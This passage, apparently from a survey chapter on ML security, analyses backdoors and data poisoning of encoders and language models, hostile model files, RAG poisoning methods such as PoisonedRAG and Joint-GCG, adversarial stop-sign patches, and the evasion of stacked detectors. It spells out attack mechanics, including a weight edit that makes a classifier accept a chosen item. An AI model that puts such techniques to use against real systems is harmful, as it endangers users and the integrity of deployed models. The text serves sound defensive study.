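Attacks designed for training a whole network weaken considerably when the feature extractor f is frozen. Requiring normal-looking images weakened the gradient attack by 27 points with the CIFAR-10 extractor, compared with about 10 in an earlier study of end-to-end training. Unlearnable examples weaken even more. These are training images with a slight pattern added so that the model learns the pattern instead of the content. On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch on such images reached 19.9% accuracy. One that started from the pretrained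 extractor and updated everything reached 68.8%, and a linear head on the frozen extractor reached 82.2%. A frozen extractor can't learn to respond to the pattern, so people who alter their own photographs to stop companies from learning from them get less protection.

These results show the limits of only particular attacks, so a better method for the third stage could do more damage. Still, a company can detect a general loss of accuracy by testing the head on photographs it trusts, although feature collision would hardly affect the results of such a test.

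### How much data an attacker needs to poison an extractor

An attacker who wants to reach many systems at once would rather poison the training data for f. Laboratories collect much of this data from the public web, and Vassilev and colleagues note that someone with little money could control a fraction of some public datasets. Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

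In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added poisoned documents to the training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant, at about 250, regardless of model or dataset size. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

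The difference between needing a fixed share of the data and a fixed number of documents matters more as datasets grow. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the smallest dataset would require 6 million poisoned tokens and the largest 260 million. With a constant number of documents, the attacker does the same work for both, and the poisoned share is 43 times smaller in the largest dataset. A filter that looks for unusually common content would therefore have a weaker signal to detect in a larger dataset.

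In the main experiments the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The study also concerns language models, so the result may not carry over to image encoders.

### Backdoors that every head inherits

A supplier can also plant a backdoor by altering a finished encoder. Because an encoder outputs representations rather than classes, the attacker can train it to give any photograph with a trigger, such as a small yellow square, nearly the same representation as a photograph of a teapot. Photographs without the square keep roughly their old representations, so accuracy tests look normal. Any head that classifies photographs of teapots as permitted will then do the same for any photograph with the square, even if the attacker has never seen that head.

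*BadEncoder* (2021) showed that classifiers for different tasks can inherit a backdoor from one encoder. The attack had high success rates and preserved the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images. It also worked on two public encoders, Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP.

Linear probing leaves the encoder f unchanged, so the backdoor stays in it. To avoid the backdoor, the head would have to reject teapots as well. Fine-tuning changes f, but only in response to the photographs in the training set. Suppose one unit inside the encoder outputs zero for every clean photograph and a large number when the yellow square appears. If the unit uses ReLU and stays off throughout training, the gradient for all the weights into and out of it is zero, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. Other layers may change enough to break the backdoor, but the training objective does not encourage this.

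Some attackers plan for fine-tuning by using latent backdoors, which Vassilev and colleagues say can survive when a company fine-tunes a model's last few layers on clean data. They also report related evidence from federated learning, in which many clients send updates to a shared model. Most backdoors there fade once the attacker's clients stop taking part regularly, but backdoors last longer in parameters that ordinary training uses little.

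Full fine-tuning may therefore weaken a backdoor, and developers use it as a repair, along with pruning and retraining. But a company that doesn't know the trigger can't test whether any of these repairs worked, or whether latent adversarial training did.

### Editing the weights

An insider who can change the head's parameters doesn't need to poison any data. In the first stage of Lu and colleagues' attack, moving them by a Euclidean distance of only 1 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.7% to about 53%.

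A careful insider would make a much less visible change. To have one prohibited photograph accepted, the insider could add a multiple of its representation h_t to the head's "permitted" row:

W_permitted ← W_permitted + c · h_t / ‖h_t‖².

This raises the "permitted" score of that photograph by c. The score of another photograph whose representation has the same length changes by c times the cosine similarity between the two representations. If c is 4 and the similarity is 0.05, the other photograph's score changes by only 0.2, and few test results will change.

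Attackers can also tamper with the training code. One attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe manipulates the randomness in dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, to lower accuracy on chosen classes. Someone who inspected the data and the written training procedure might find nothing wrong. Program verification could help in principle, but training is partly random, so the correct result is hard to specify exactly.

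### Model files that run code

Many model files can hold code as well as numbers. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can run code when a program opens the file, and its documentation warns against opening files from untrusted sources. Code in a hostile file could read or replace the marketplace's private head or copy its customers' data, which would give an outsider much of an insider's access.

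Formats that store only weights reduce the danger, but the company still has to get the network's structure, any custom layers and the preprocessing code from somewhere. Formats described as safe have also had flaws. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 vulnerability in the .keras format that let a file run arbitrary code even in safe mode. Hugging Face added one supplier's detection rules for it, but other scanners on the site still missed the attack weeks later.

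Such scanners look for known patterns inside a file. Digregorio and colleagues instead open the file in a controlled environment and watch what it does. Loading a model should involve only a narrow set of actions, such as reading the model file and reserving memory. Their program, RE-MOAT, records requests to the operating system and flags any action not on a list of expected ones. It uses separate lists for loading a model and for making predictions with it. They based the lists on about 1,600 models and checked every entry by hand.

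RE-MOAT detected all 31 test exploits, including four based on a vulnerability that wasn't public at the time. Digregorio and colleagues also used it to load 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. They inspected only the flagged files, so we don't know how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. The test also covered only loading, so it would have missed a file whose malicious code runs at the first prediction.

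A smaller comparison used 334 files with known labels. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocked every malicious file but also rejected 117 of the 275 harmless ones, which helps explain why users turn such protections off. RE-MOAT made no errors, partly because Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 files from malicious to harmless. Under the original labels, it would have missed all 21. The relabelling is reasonable, as 18 of those files did little more than print a message.

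RE-MOAT makes no claim about attackers who try to evade its monitoring. A hostile file might detect a test environment and behave normally there. RE-MOAT also doesn't protect against encoder backdoors, because multiplying by poisoned weights requires the same system calls as multiplying by clean ones.

### Poisoning on behalf of another attacker

An attacker can also poison data to make someone else's later attack easier. Suppose a competitor wants to know whether the marketplace trained its head on many photographs of kettles. An accomplice adds 100 kettle photographs labelled "prohibited". If the honest data contains only 20 kettle photographs labelled "permitted", the head will probably learn to reject kettles, but if it contains 500, the head will probably accept them. The competitor can then upload a few kettle photographs and infer from the results roughly how many the honest data contained.

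This is a form of property inference, an attack that learns general facts about the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoning made these attacks more effective. Duddu and colleagues found earlier work in which poisoning also helped attackers identify or reconstruct individual training examples and find adversarial examples. They attribute many of these cases to memorisation. Poisoning can add rare examples, which models tend to memorise, or widen the difference between how the model treats its training data and other data.

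Poisoning can also make a later attack less effective. Duddu and colleagues tested five unexplored combinations of attacks. In the only one with a training-time attacker, they predicted that poisoning would make a model harder to copy. They planted a backdoor in the model, then trained a copy on its answers to up to 25,000 queries. At 25,000 queries, poisoning 5% of the training data reduced fidelity, the share of test images on which the copy and the original agree, from 89.6% to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 40.1% on CIFAR-100.

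The result supports the prediction, but the poisoning also cut the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.2% to 33.7%, a much larger drop than a careful attacker would want. A model that is often wrong may be harder to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show how a backdoor that preserved ordinary accuracy would affect copying.

The other four combinations involved only attacks on finished models, and in these the first attack generally helped the second. For example, an attacker tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the faces in a training set had a certain attribute. The attacker was right 70% of the time when using independently trained models for comparison, and at least 98% of the time when using copies extracted from the target model. A company that limits queries to prevent copying therefore also makes some privacy attacks harder.

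### Matching defences to the attack

Defences against one kind of tampering often do nothing about another.

| Defence | Poisoned data | Altered parameters | Hostile file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | No | Yes, after signing | Only if added after signing |
| Safe file formats | No | No | Partly |
| Run-time analysis | No | No | Yes, unless the code evades it |
| Data filtering | Partly | No | No |
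| Backdoor detection | Partly | Partly | No |

A digital signature protects a model file much as a tag protects a representation in transit, by letting the marketplace check that an encoder is exactly the file the laboratory released. The marketplace can also sign its own head, but this protects the head only if the people who can edit it don't hold the signing key. A signature can't show that the laboratory's data was clean or that its staff were honest. Provenance records help with part of this problem because they document where the data came from and who changed it. They make a poisoned example easier to trace, but a photograph can still be poisoned when the record correctly identifies the website it came from.

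The marketplace can filter the head's training data because it holds that data, but only the laboratory can filter the data used to train a public encoder. One filtering method measures accuracy with and without each example and removes examples that lower it. Other methods detect outliers or clusters in representation space. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks.

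Voting can limit the damage from examples that pass the filter. Suppose the marketplace splits 3,000 labelled photographs into 50 groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each photograph without regard to the others, and trains a separate head on each group. An added photograph can then affect only one head. If 40 heads reject an item and 10 accept it, an attacker would have to change 15 votes to force a tie, so 14 poisoned photographs can't change the answer. Training 50 image networks would take a lot of compute, but training 50 linear heads on stored representations takes little. Voting reduces accuracy, because each head learns from only 60 photographs. It also doesn't protect against a backdoor in f, since all 50 heads would inherit it.

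Backdoor detectors examine the finished model. Some search for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers, which works best when the trigger has a fixed shape and position. Others train a second model to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, but this can require thousands of example networks. *BadEncoder* found the defences it tested insufficient. Without further assumptions, a backdoor is also theoretically indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For instance, a detector can't determine whether a yellow square is a trigger or a genuine logo on permitted goods.

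If someone discovers an attack after deployment, poison forensics can sometimes trace it to particular training examples. To use this method, the marketplace has to keep the photographs and labels used to train each version of its head. It can trace an attack to the encoder's training data only if the laboratory has kept that data and is willing to search it.

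## Pipelines of several models

In the pipelines described so far, the head g received only the extractor f's output. Many systems instead chain complete models that different organisations trained for different jobs. Suppose the marketplace adds a shopping assistant. A buyer asks for a good kettle, a search model picks five product pages, and a language model reads them and recommends a kettle. Sellers write the product pages, so they control much of what the language model reads.

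This design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search model, or retriever, uses an encoder f to turn the question q and each document d into representations. It selects the k documents most similar to the question, for example those with the largest dot products f(q)·f(d). The language model g then reads the text of those documents, not their representations. A planted document therefore needs a representation that gets it selected and a text that changes the answer. An attacker who disrupts a vision-language model through its encoder doesn't have to get the altered picture selected, because it always reaches the language model.

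### One document, two conditions

Selection has no useful gradient, for the same reason as rounding: a small change in f(d) usually leaves the same k documents selected. The attacker therefore uses a separate loss for each stage. L_ret falls as the planted document becomes more similar to the question. L_ans is the negative log-probability that g gives the attacker's chosen answer after reading the document. The attacker can combine them in three ways:

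- As a constraint: minimise L_ans, provided that the document stays among the k selected.
- As a weighted sum: minimise αL_ret + (1 − α)L_ans, with α between 0 and 1.
- In alternating steps: lower L_ret for a while, then L_ans, and repeat.

The constraint describes the goal most accurately, but checking it requires knowing how similar the competing documents are. A weighted sum doesn't require this knowledge, but a poor choice of α can produce a document that succeeds at only one stage. Alternating steps are simple to program, but each step can undo the previous one.

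The stages conflict when their gradients point in partly opposite directions. Suppose the gradient of L_ret is (1, 0) and that of L_ans is (−0.6, 0.8). A small step of length η against the second gradient lowers L_ans by η but raises L_ret by 0.6η. The gradients sum to (0.4, 0.8), and a step of −η times that sum lowers each loss by 0.4η. If the gradients were exactly opposite, no small step would lower both losses. The conflict is harder to manage in text, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, and a word that helps the attack at one stage may make it fail at the other.

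### Giving each stage its own text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the conflict by using a separate piece of text for each condition. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports the answer. The attacker checks that a model given only this passage produces the wrong answer, then puts the question itself in front of the passage, since no other text is more similar to the question. This version requires no access to the system's retriever, language model or existing documents. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead use gradients to find an opening that makes the combined text even more similar to the question.

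The tests used 100 questions from each of three collections, which each held 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine texts. For each question, the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five texts. The table shows results for Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, with PaLM 2 as the language model.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved texts | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
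| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Text optimised only for the language model | 0% | 2% |
| The question, then the passage | 96% | 97% |
| Optimised opening, then the passage | 100% | 97% |

Optimising the opening of the planted passages sometimes made the attack less successful. On the MS-MARCO collection with LLaMA-2-13B, it raised the share of retrieved texts that were planted from 89% to 94% but lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to 74%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word substitutions slightly changed the passages' meaning, and that the original question had also helped steer the answer.

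In most of these tests, the language model read almost nothing except planted text, but the attacks can work with less. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, planted only one of the PoisonedRAG passages per question, the attack still produced the attacker's answer for 27% to 60% of questions, depending on the models and the collection. The objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that such attacks work only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer is therefore too strong.

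### Combining gradients from different vocabularies

Wang and colleagues then improved the single document by optimising 32 extra tokens at its start. Their attacker has the parameters of both models and can see which documents the system retrieves. The method builds on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, computes the loss for a sample of them, and keeps the best.

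For each position in the text, GCG's gradient has one number per token in the model's vocabulary. The retriever and the language model have different vocabularies and may split the same text at different places, so the attacker can't simply add their gradients. The method first makes them match:

1. It trains a small network on tokens that both vocabularies contain. The network learns to convert the language model's vector for a token into the retriever's vector for it.
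2. It uses least squares to express each retriever token as a mixture of converted language-model tokens. The mixtures form a matrix that translates the retriever's gradient into the language model's vocabulary.
3. It aligns the positions through individual characters. Each retriever token passes its gradient to its characters, and each language-model token receives the average over its own characters.

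For the third step, suppose the retriever splits "kettle" into "ket" and "tle", with values of 0.6 and 0.2 for some replacement, while the language model treats the word as one token. If each character is given its token's value, the average over the whole word is 0.4. The attack then adds the two models' gradients with weights α and 1 − α.

It sets α according to the planted document's lead over the best genuine one, divided by the average gap between neighbouring documents in the ranking. The aim is to protect the document's rank when it is in danger. As printed, however, the formula gives the retriever 88% of the weight when the document leads by two gaps and only 12% when it trails by two. This is the opposite of what the aim requires, so a minus sign may be missing.

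The table shows results on NQ with Llama 3 as the language model and two retrievers. LIAR is an earlier attack that alternates between the stages and reserves 16 tokens for each.

| Attack | Contriever: retrieved | Contriever: attacker's answer | BGE: retrieved | BGE: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the language model only | 72.0% | 72.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| LIAR | 93.3% | 89.0% | 100% | 89.3% |
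| Joint-GCG | 99.0% | 92.0% | 100% | 93.0% |

When the pipeline used Contriever, retrieval limited the attack that ignored the retriever, so targeting both stages added 20 points. BGE usually retrieved the document anyway, and the two attacks performed equally well.

The translation between vocabularies contributed little. On the same task with Contriever, the attack scored 91.0% without the translation when it still judged each candidate replacement by both losses. It scored 86.7% with the translation when it judged candidates by the language model's loss alone. Over six combinations of collection and language model, removing the translation lowered the score by about 1 point on average, while removing the retriever's loss from the choice of candidates lowered it by about 3. An attacker could therefore skip the translation, since computing both losses for a finished text doesn't require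 a shared vocabulary.

The attack's success also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. On MS-MARCO with Contriever and Llama 3, the success rate fell from 94% to 62% when the attacker had to invent the competing documents; without any optimisation, it was 51%. With BGE, documents optimised for Llama 3 succeeded 41% of the time on Qwen2, compared with 92% for documents optimised for Qwen2 itself and 27% for unoptimised ones.

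### More stages between search and answer

Many RAG systems cut documents into chunks before the search and use a reranker after it. A reranker is a slower model that compares the question with each retrieved text in more detail and passes on only the best. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. On NQ with GPT-4o, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 88% to 13%, and that of the Joint-GCG attack fell from 94% to 32%.

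Their own attack maximises a weighted sum of four terms: similarity to the question, the reranker's score, the coherence of each chunk, and a penalty for scores that change when the chunk boundaries move. It succeeded 92% of the time in the full pipeline, compared with 14% when it used only the similarity term.

The contribution of each term is less certain. The paper's text describes removing the reranker term as the most damaging single change, but its table shows a larger drop from removing the coherence term. The paper also reports 56% success without the reranker term and only 45% with a small weight on it, which is hard to explain. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent reason to doubt the highest success rates. It tested 13 attacks and found that success dropped significantly on expanded versions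 of the usual question sets, although more elaborate RAG designs remained vulnerable.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system much like the marketplace's assistant. A retriever selected ten Amazon products, and a reranker passed five of them to a language model, which recommended three. The attacker altered the description of a product that the reranker had originally ranked tenth.

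Only attacks that used another language model to write persuasive text remained strong, with success rates of 40% to 59%. A fixed instruction to promote the product succeeded in 12% to 18% of cases, because the added text often stopped the retriever from selecting the product. Attacks that optimised tokens by gradient succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases. They did no better when the product was guaranteed a place among the ten, so retrieval wasn't their main obstacle.

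### Why stage success rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose a tester tries 100 planted documents. The retriever selects 60 of them, and in a separate test where the language model reads every document, 50 change the answer. Multiplying 60% by 50% suggests that 30 documents would pass both stages. In fact, the number can be anywhere from 10 to 50. It can't exceed 50, because only 50 documents change the answer. At most 40 + 50 = 90 documents fail at least one test, so at least 10 pass both. In general, for success rates a and b on the same cases,

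max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(a, b).

The product ab is correct only if success at one stage is independent of success at the other. The true figure is closer to the lower limit when the stages have conflicting requirements, for example when the words that get a document selected also weaken its message. It is closer to the upper limit when the same questions are easy to attack at both stages.

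Yin and colleagues' results show how far the product can be from the true value. In the table, "guaranteed" means that the altered product was always among the ten products that reached the reranker. BM25 is a keyword search method, and dense retrieval compares representations.

| Attack and retriever | Retrieved | Recommended, if guaranteed | Product | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
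| Fixed instruction, BM25 | 50.5% | 41.0% | 20.7% | 12.0% |
| Fixed instruction, dense | 68.0% | 46.0% | 31.3% | 17.5% |
| CORE-Reason, BM25 | 91.0% | 44.5% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| CORE-Reason, dense | 98.5% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 59.0% |

CORE-Reason, one of the attacks written by a language model, did better than the upper limit in the full pipeline. Its text repeated the buyer's query, which moved the product up the retriever's ranking. The guaranteed test kept the product at its old position, so the limit doesn't apply to the full pipeline.

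An item's position in the input also affects later stages. When Yin and colleagues moved an altered product from sixth to tenth place in the input, the reranker ranked it in the top three more often, but the language model recommended it less often. A success rate measured at one stage therefore holds only for the inputs that the earlier stages supplied in that test.

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the overall rate if each is conditional, counting only the cases that survived the previous stage. For the fixed instruction with BM25, the retriever selected 50.5% of the products, the reranker passed on 30.7% of those, and the language model recommended 77.4% of the products it received. Multiplying these rates gives 12.0%, which matches the measured overall rate. But a tester has to run the whole pipeline to obtain the conditional rates, and that run already gives the overall rate.

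### Hiding a stop sign from a self-driving car

A self-driving car can also be a chain of models. A detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections over time, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes. Earlier researchers designed printed patches that made detectors miss stop signs, but measured success by the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these attacks would make a car run a stop sign.

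They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system, and standard controllers.

The detectors missed between 5.2% and 71.2% of the altered signs, averaged over the distance ranges. But none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at speeds of 25 to 35 mph where the car stopped properly for an unaltered sign.

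The attack also added only about 5 points to the highest miss rate, 71.2%. That rate is for YOLOv2, an older detector that never found even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate on the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%.

The tracker explains most of the remaining gap. In Apollo's settings, it starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses all of any given six frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The car also only needs to recognise the sign before it has to brake. At 30 mph, it needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacks on YOLOv3 still left a 90.4% detection rate between 15 and 20 metres.

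The simulation dropped each detection independently, but on a real road, glare or a bad angle could affect many frames in a row. Long runs of misses would make the tracker lose the sign more often, while long runs of detections would help it find the sign, so the simulated violation rates could be too low or too high.

### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to how the attacker generates the patch. Earlier attacks trained on all sign sizes equally, but when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign is small and distant in most frames. Distance is proportional to 1/s, where s is the sign's size in pixels, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The new attack samples sizes in this proportion. It also uses only the critical range, the distances at which the car can still stop in time and the detector would otherwise detect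 the sign.

| Attack and detector | Misses, all distances | Misses, critical range | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 100% at 35 mph |

The results were weaker at lower speeds, where the car can brake later. At 25 mph, violations rose only to 40% with YOLOv3 and 10% with YOLOv5.

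A small change in the detector's average miss rate can greatly change the car's behavior. For RP₂, changing only the distribution of sizes raised the overall miss rate from 71.2% to 74.2% and the violation rate from 0% to 90%. The extra misses came in the critical range of distances, where the miss rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%.

Although the older stop-sign attacks failed, collisions occurred in 47% of simulated runs on average with an older patch printed on a T-shirt to hide a pedestrian, and in 82% with the redesigned version. The comparison doesn't include collision rates for an ordinary T-shirt, so part of the 47% may be due to the detectors rather than the patch.

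### When later stages absorb or amplify an error

Tracking and braking settings determine how much error the car can tolerate. With Apollo's tracker settings and braking at 6 m/s², the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations at 35 mph. The violation rate rose to 20% with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², and to 50% with a tracker that dropped objects after five misses instead of six and needed only three detections to start tracking. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to recognise the sign from further away, where the patch works better.

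Commercial cars may be harder to fool in this way. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many commercial sign-recognition systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent the system from detecting it even once. If the system has five independent chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% success rate against each, the sign stays hidden 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

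The same memory can amplify the opposite attack, which makes the system detect a sign that isn't there. If a single false detection is enough, an attack with an independent 20% chance of working at each of five moments has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of working at least once.

Driving also has a feedback loop, because each steering decision changes the next camera image. Suppose an attack pushes the car 10 cm sideways at every step. If the controller removes half of the existing error each time, the car settles 20 cm off course. If the existing error grows by 10% each time, the car is about 1.6 metres off course after ten steps. A test on recorded video can't show this difference, because the recording stays the same whatever the car does.

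Newer studies therefore run attacks in closed loop, where the system's decisions affect its later inputs. *AD²* (2026) uses a simulator to compare how driving systems perform with and without attacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tests attacks on the images, network and software of physical vehicles that follow a road by camera. It measures changes in steering control, computing load and responsiveness over standard 13-second runs.

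### Checking one component against another

A system with several sensors can compare their results. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They didn't test this, and they don't consider it a fundamental defence, since earlier work had produced objects that were hard to detect with either sensor.

The earlier limits on joint success apply to such a check. If an attack makes the camera miss 60% of pedestrians and LiDAR miss 5%, both sensors miss the same 0% to 5% of pedestrians. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian would therefore miss at most 5%. However, an attacker could then make the car brake for no reason by fooling only one sensor. Requiring both sensors to detect a pedestrian before braking would prevent that but make pedestrians easier to hide. LiDAR is also less useful for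 stop signs, because a sign's shape is easier to determine with a laser than its meaning.

A RAG system can check whether separate documents support the same answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. Suppose the system treats each of ten retrieved passages as its own group, and eight would give the correct answer without an attack. If two planted passages replace two of those eight, the correct answer still has six votes against at most four. To count votes correctly, the system must reliably recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

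Voting wouldn't help against PoisonedRAG's main attack, in which planted texts usually fill all five places. Retrieving more passages would force the attacker to plant more. Using a second database could also help, but only if the attacker can't write to both. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) tests systems with one and with two poisoned databases. Voting also makes it harder to answer questions that require facts from several documents, because those facts may be split among groups. It suits the shopping assistant poorly, because each seller's page may be the only source on that seller's kettle.

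The marketplace could instead have the retriever pass only the product number, price, average rating and delivery time to the language model. An instruction hidden in a description would then never reach the language model. A seller could still enter false values, but the marketplace can check most of these against its own records. However, the assistant could no longer answer questions about details that appear only in descriptions, such as whether a kettle's lid comes off.

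A less restrictive option is to filter the descriptions before passing them on. The two strongest attacks in Yin and colleagues' tests evaded three ready-made filters almost completely. Yin and colleagues also trained a small filter on examples of the same attacks. It caught nearly all of them, but when one document in ten was an attack, about 29% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The tests didn't include sellers who rewrite their descriptions until the filter accepts them.

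## Combining defences and testing the whole pipeline

The table matches each stage of a pipeline to the defences described so far, and to an attacker that each one leaves untouched.

| Stage | Defence | What it assumes | Attacker it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Area scaling, or a median filter before resizing | The attack relies on pixels that resizing would skip | One who changes every pixel slightly |
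| Preprocessing | Purification | Added noise drowns out the perturbation | One who optimises through the purifier |
| Extractor | Adversarial training | Attacks stay within the training budget, on similar pictures | One who changes h, the weights or the training data |
| Head | Adversarial linear probing, declining close cases | The extractor still separates the classes | One who can move h far past the boundary |
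| Representation | Authentication tags | The attacker lacks the key | Whoever computes h |
| Representation | Latent adversarial training | Harmful shifts in h are shorter than r | One whose trigger moves h further |
| Training data | Filtering, voting among heads | Poisoned examples are few or unusual | A supplier who altered the encoder |
| Stored parameters | Signatures | The signer was honest | A supplier who planted a backdoor before signing |
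| Model file | Weights-only formats, run-time analysis | Hostile code shows itself during the check | A supplier of poisoned weights |
| Several models | Cross-checks between sensors or documents | The attacker can't fool both sources | One who can write to both |

A marketplace that checks signatures and also trains its head on attacked photographs defends against two attackers, but has only one defence against each. Experiments testing whether two defences against the same attacker are stronger than one have mostly been discouraging.

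### Three detectors against one attacker

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. The first was a classifier trained to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones. The second did the same using the output of an inner layer of the network. The third measured how typical a picture's final representation was. The combined system rejected a picture if any detector flagged it.

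The attacker knew about all three and turned them into one function. Let D_j(x) be positive when detector j flags x. Then

D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x))

is positive when at least one does. The attacker adds "rejected" to the classifier as an extra class, with a score of (D(x) + 1) times the highest ordinary score. If that highest score is positive, "rejected" wins exactly when D(x) is positive. The rest is an ordinary attack that looks for any wrong class except "rejected".

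On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, fooling the classifier alone took a change with an average Euclidean length of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the image, each pixel value would move by less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

The detectors had many of the same weaknesses. Pictures made to evade only the second detector also evaded the first 51% of the time and the third 92% of the time. These rates imply that between 43% and 51% of the pictures evaded all three. The third detector added very little, since pictures that evaded either of the others also evaded it more than 90% of the time.

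He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, whose parts are meant to complement each other. This defence classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The attacks succeeded on every picture, though the samples held only about 100 pictures per dataset. The table shows the average change the attacks needed.

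| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, compared with the original | 4.76 | 0.601 |

For digits, fooling the combination took a change 23% larger than fooling its stronger part. On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared weaker than the version with fewer colours alone, but only because the attack on that version must have missed smaller changes that would have worked. A picture that evades the combined detector gets similar probabilities in all three versions, so it should nearly always fool the version with fewer colours too. A measured distortion is only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, and a tester who attacks the parts less carefully than the combination, or the reverse, can get the comparison badly wrong.

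*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about weak defences and argues that many diverse ones can complement each other. It trains a separate classifier on each of many transformed versions of the data and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The disagreement is about transfer, meaning whether a change that fools one classifier usually fools the others. If it does, fifty classifiers are not much better than one. If it doesn't, the attacker has to find a change that fools most of them at once, and a tester has to try that attack before claiming that variety helped.

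### Attacks designed for the defence

By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences, almost all of which had been published with such a test. They defeated all thirteen using only known techniques, and most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended baseline. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample. In 2025, a large re-evaluation of defences for language models also found that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of them.

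The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence at once, including preprocessing, and making the attack more complicated only if that fails. A defence with many parts often depends on one or two of them, so an attacker can ignore the rest. Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often used feature collision, the technique from clean-label poisoning. It makes an input's representation match that of an ordinary picture from another class, so a detector that examines the representation finds nothing unusual.

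They also found that many defences made adversarial training worse when added to it. Adversarial training works only if the attack inside the training loop finds harmful changes. If the extra defence spoils the gradient, that attack finds mostly harmless changes, and the network does not learn to resist the harmful ones.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 90. Either attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves 10%. The paper also says that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete, and that a modified defence needs a new one. In a pipeline, a new version of the encoder or the resizing library should count as a modification.

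### A vote over noisy copies

Testing can't prove that no attack exists, and the bounds obtained by multiplying the stages' Lipschitz constants are usually loose. Randomised smoothing gives a proof for the whole pipeline and doesn't require access to its internals.

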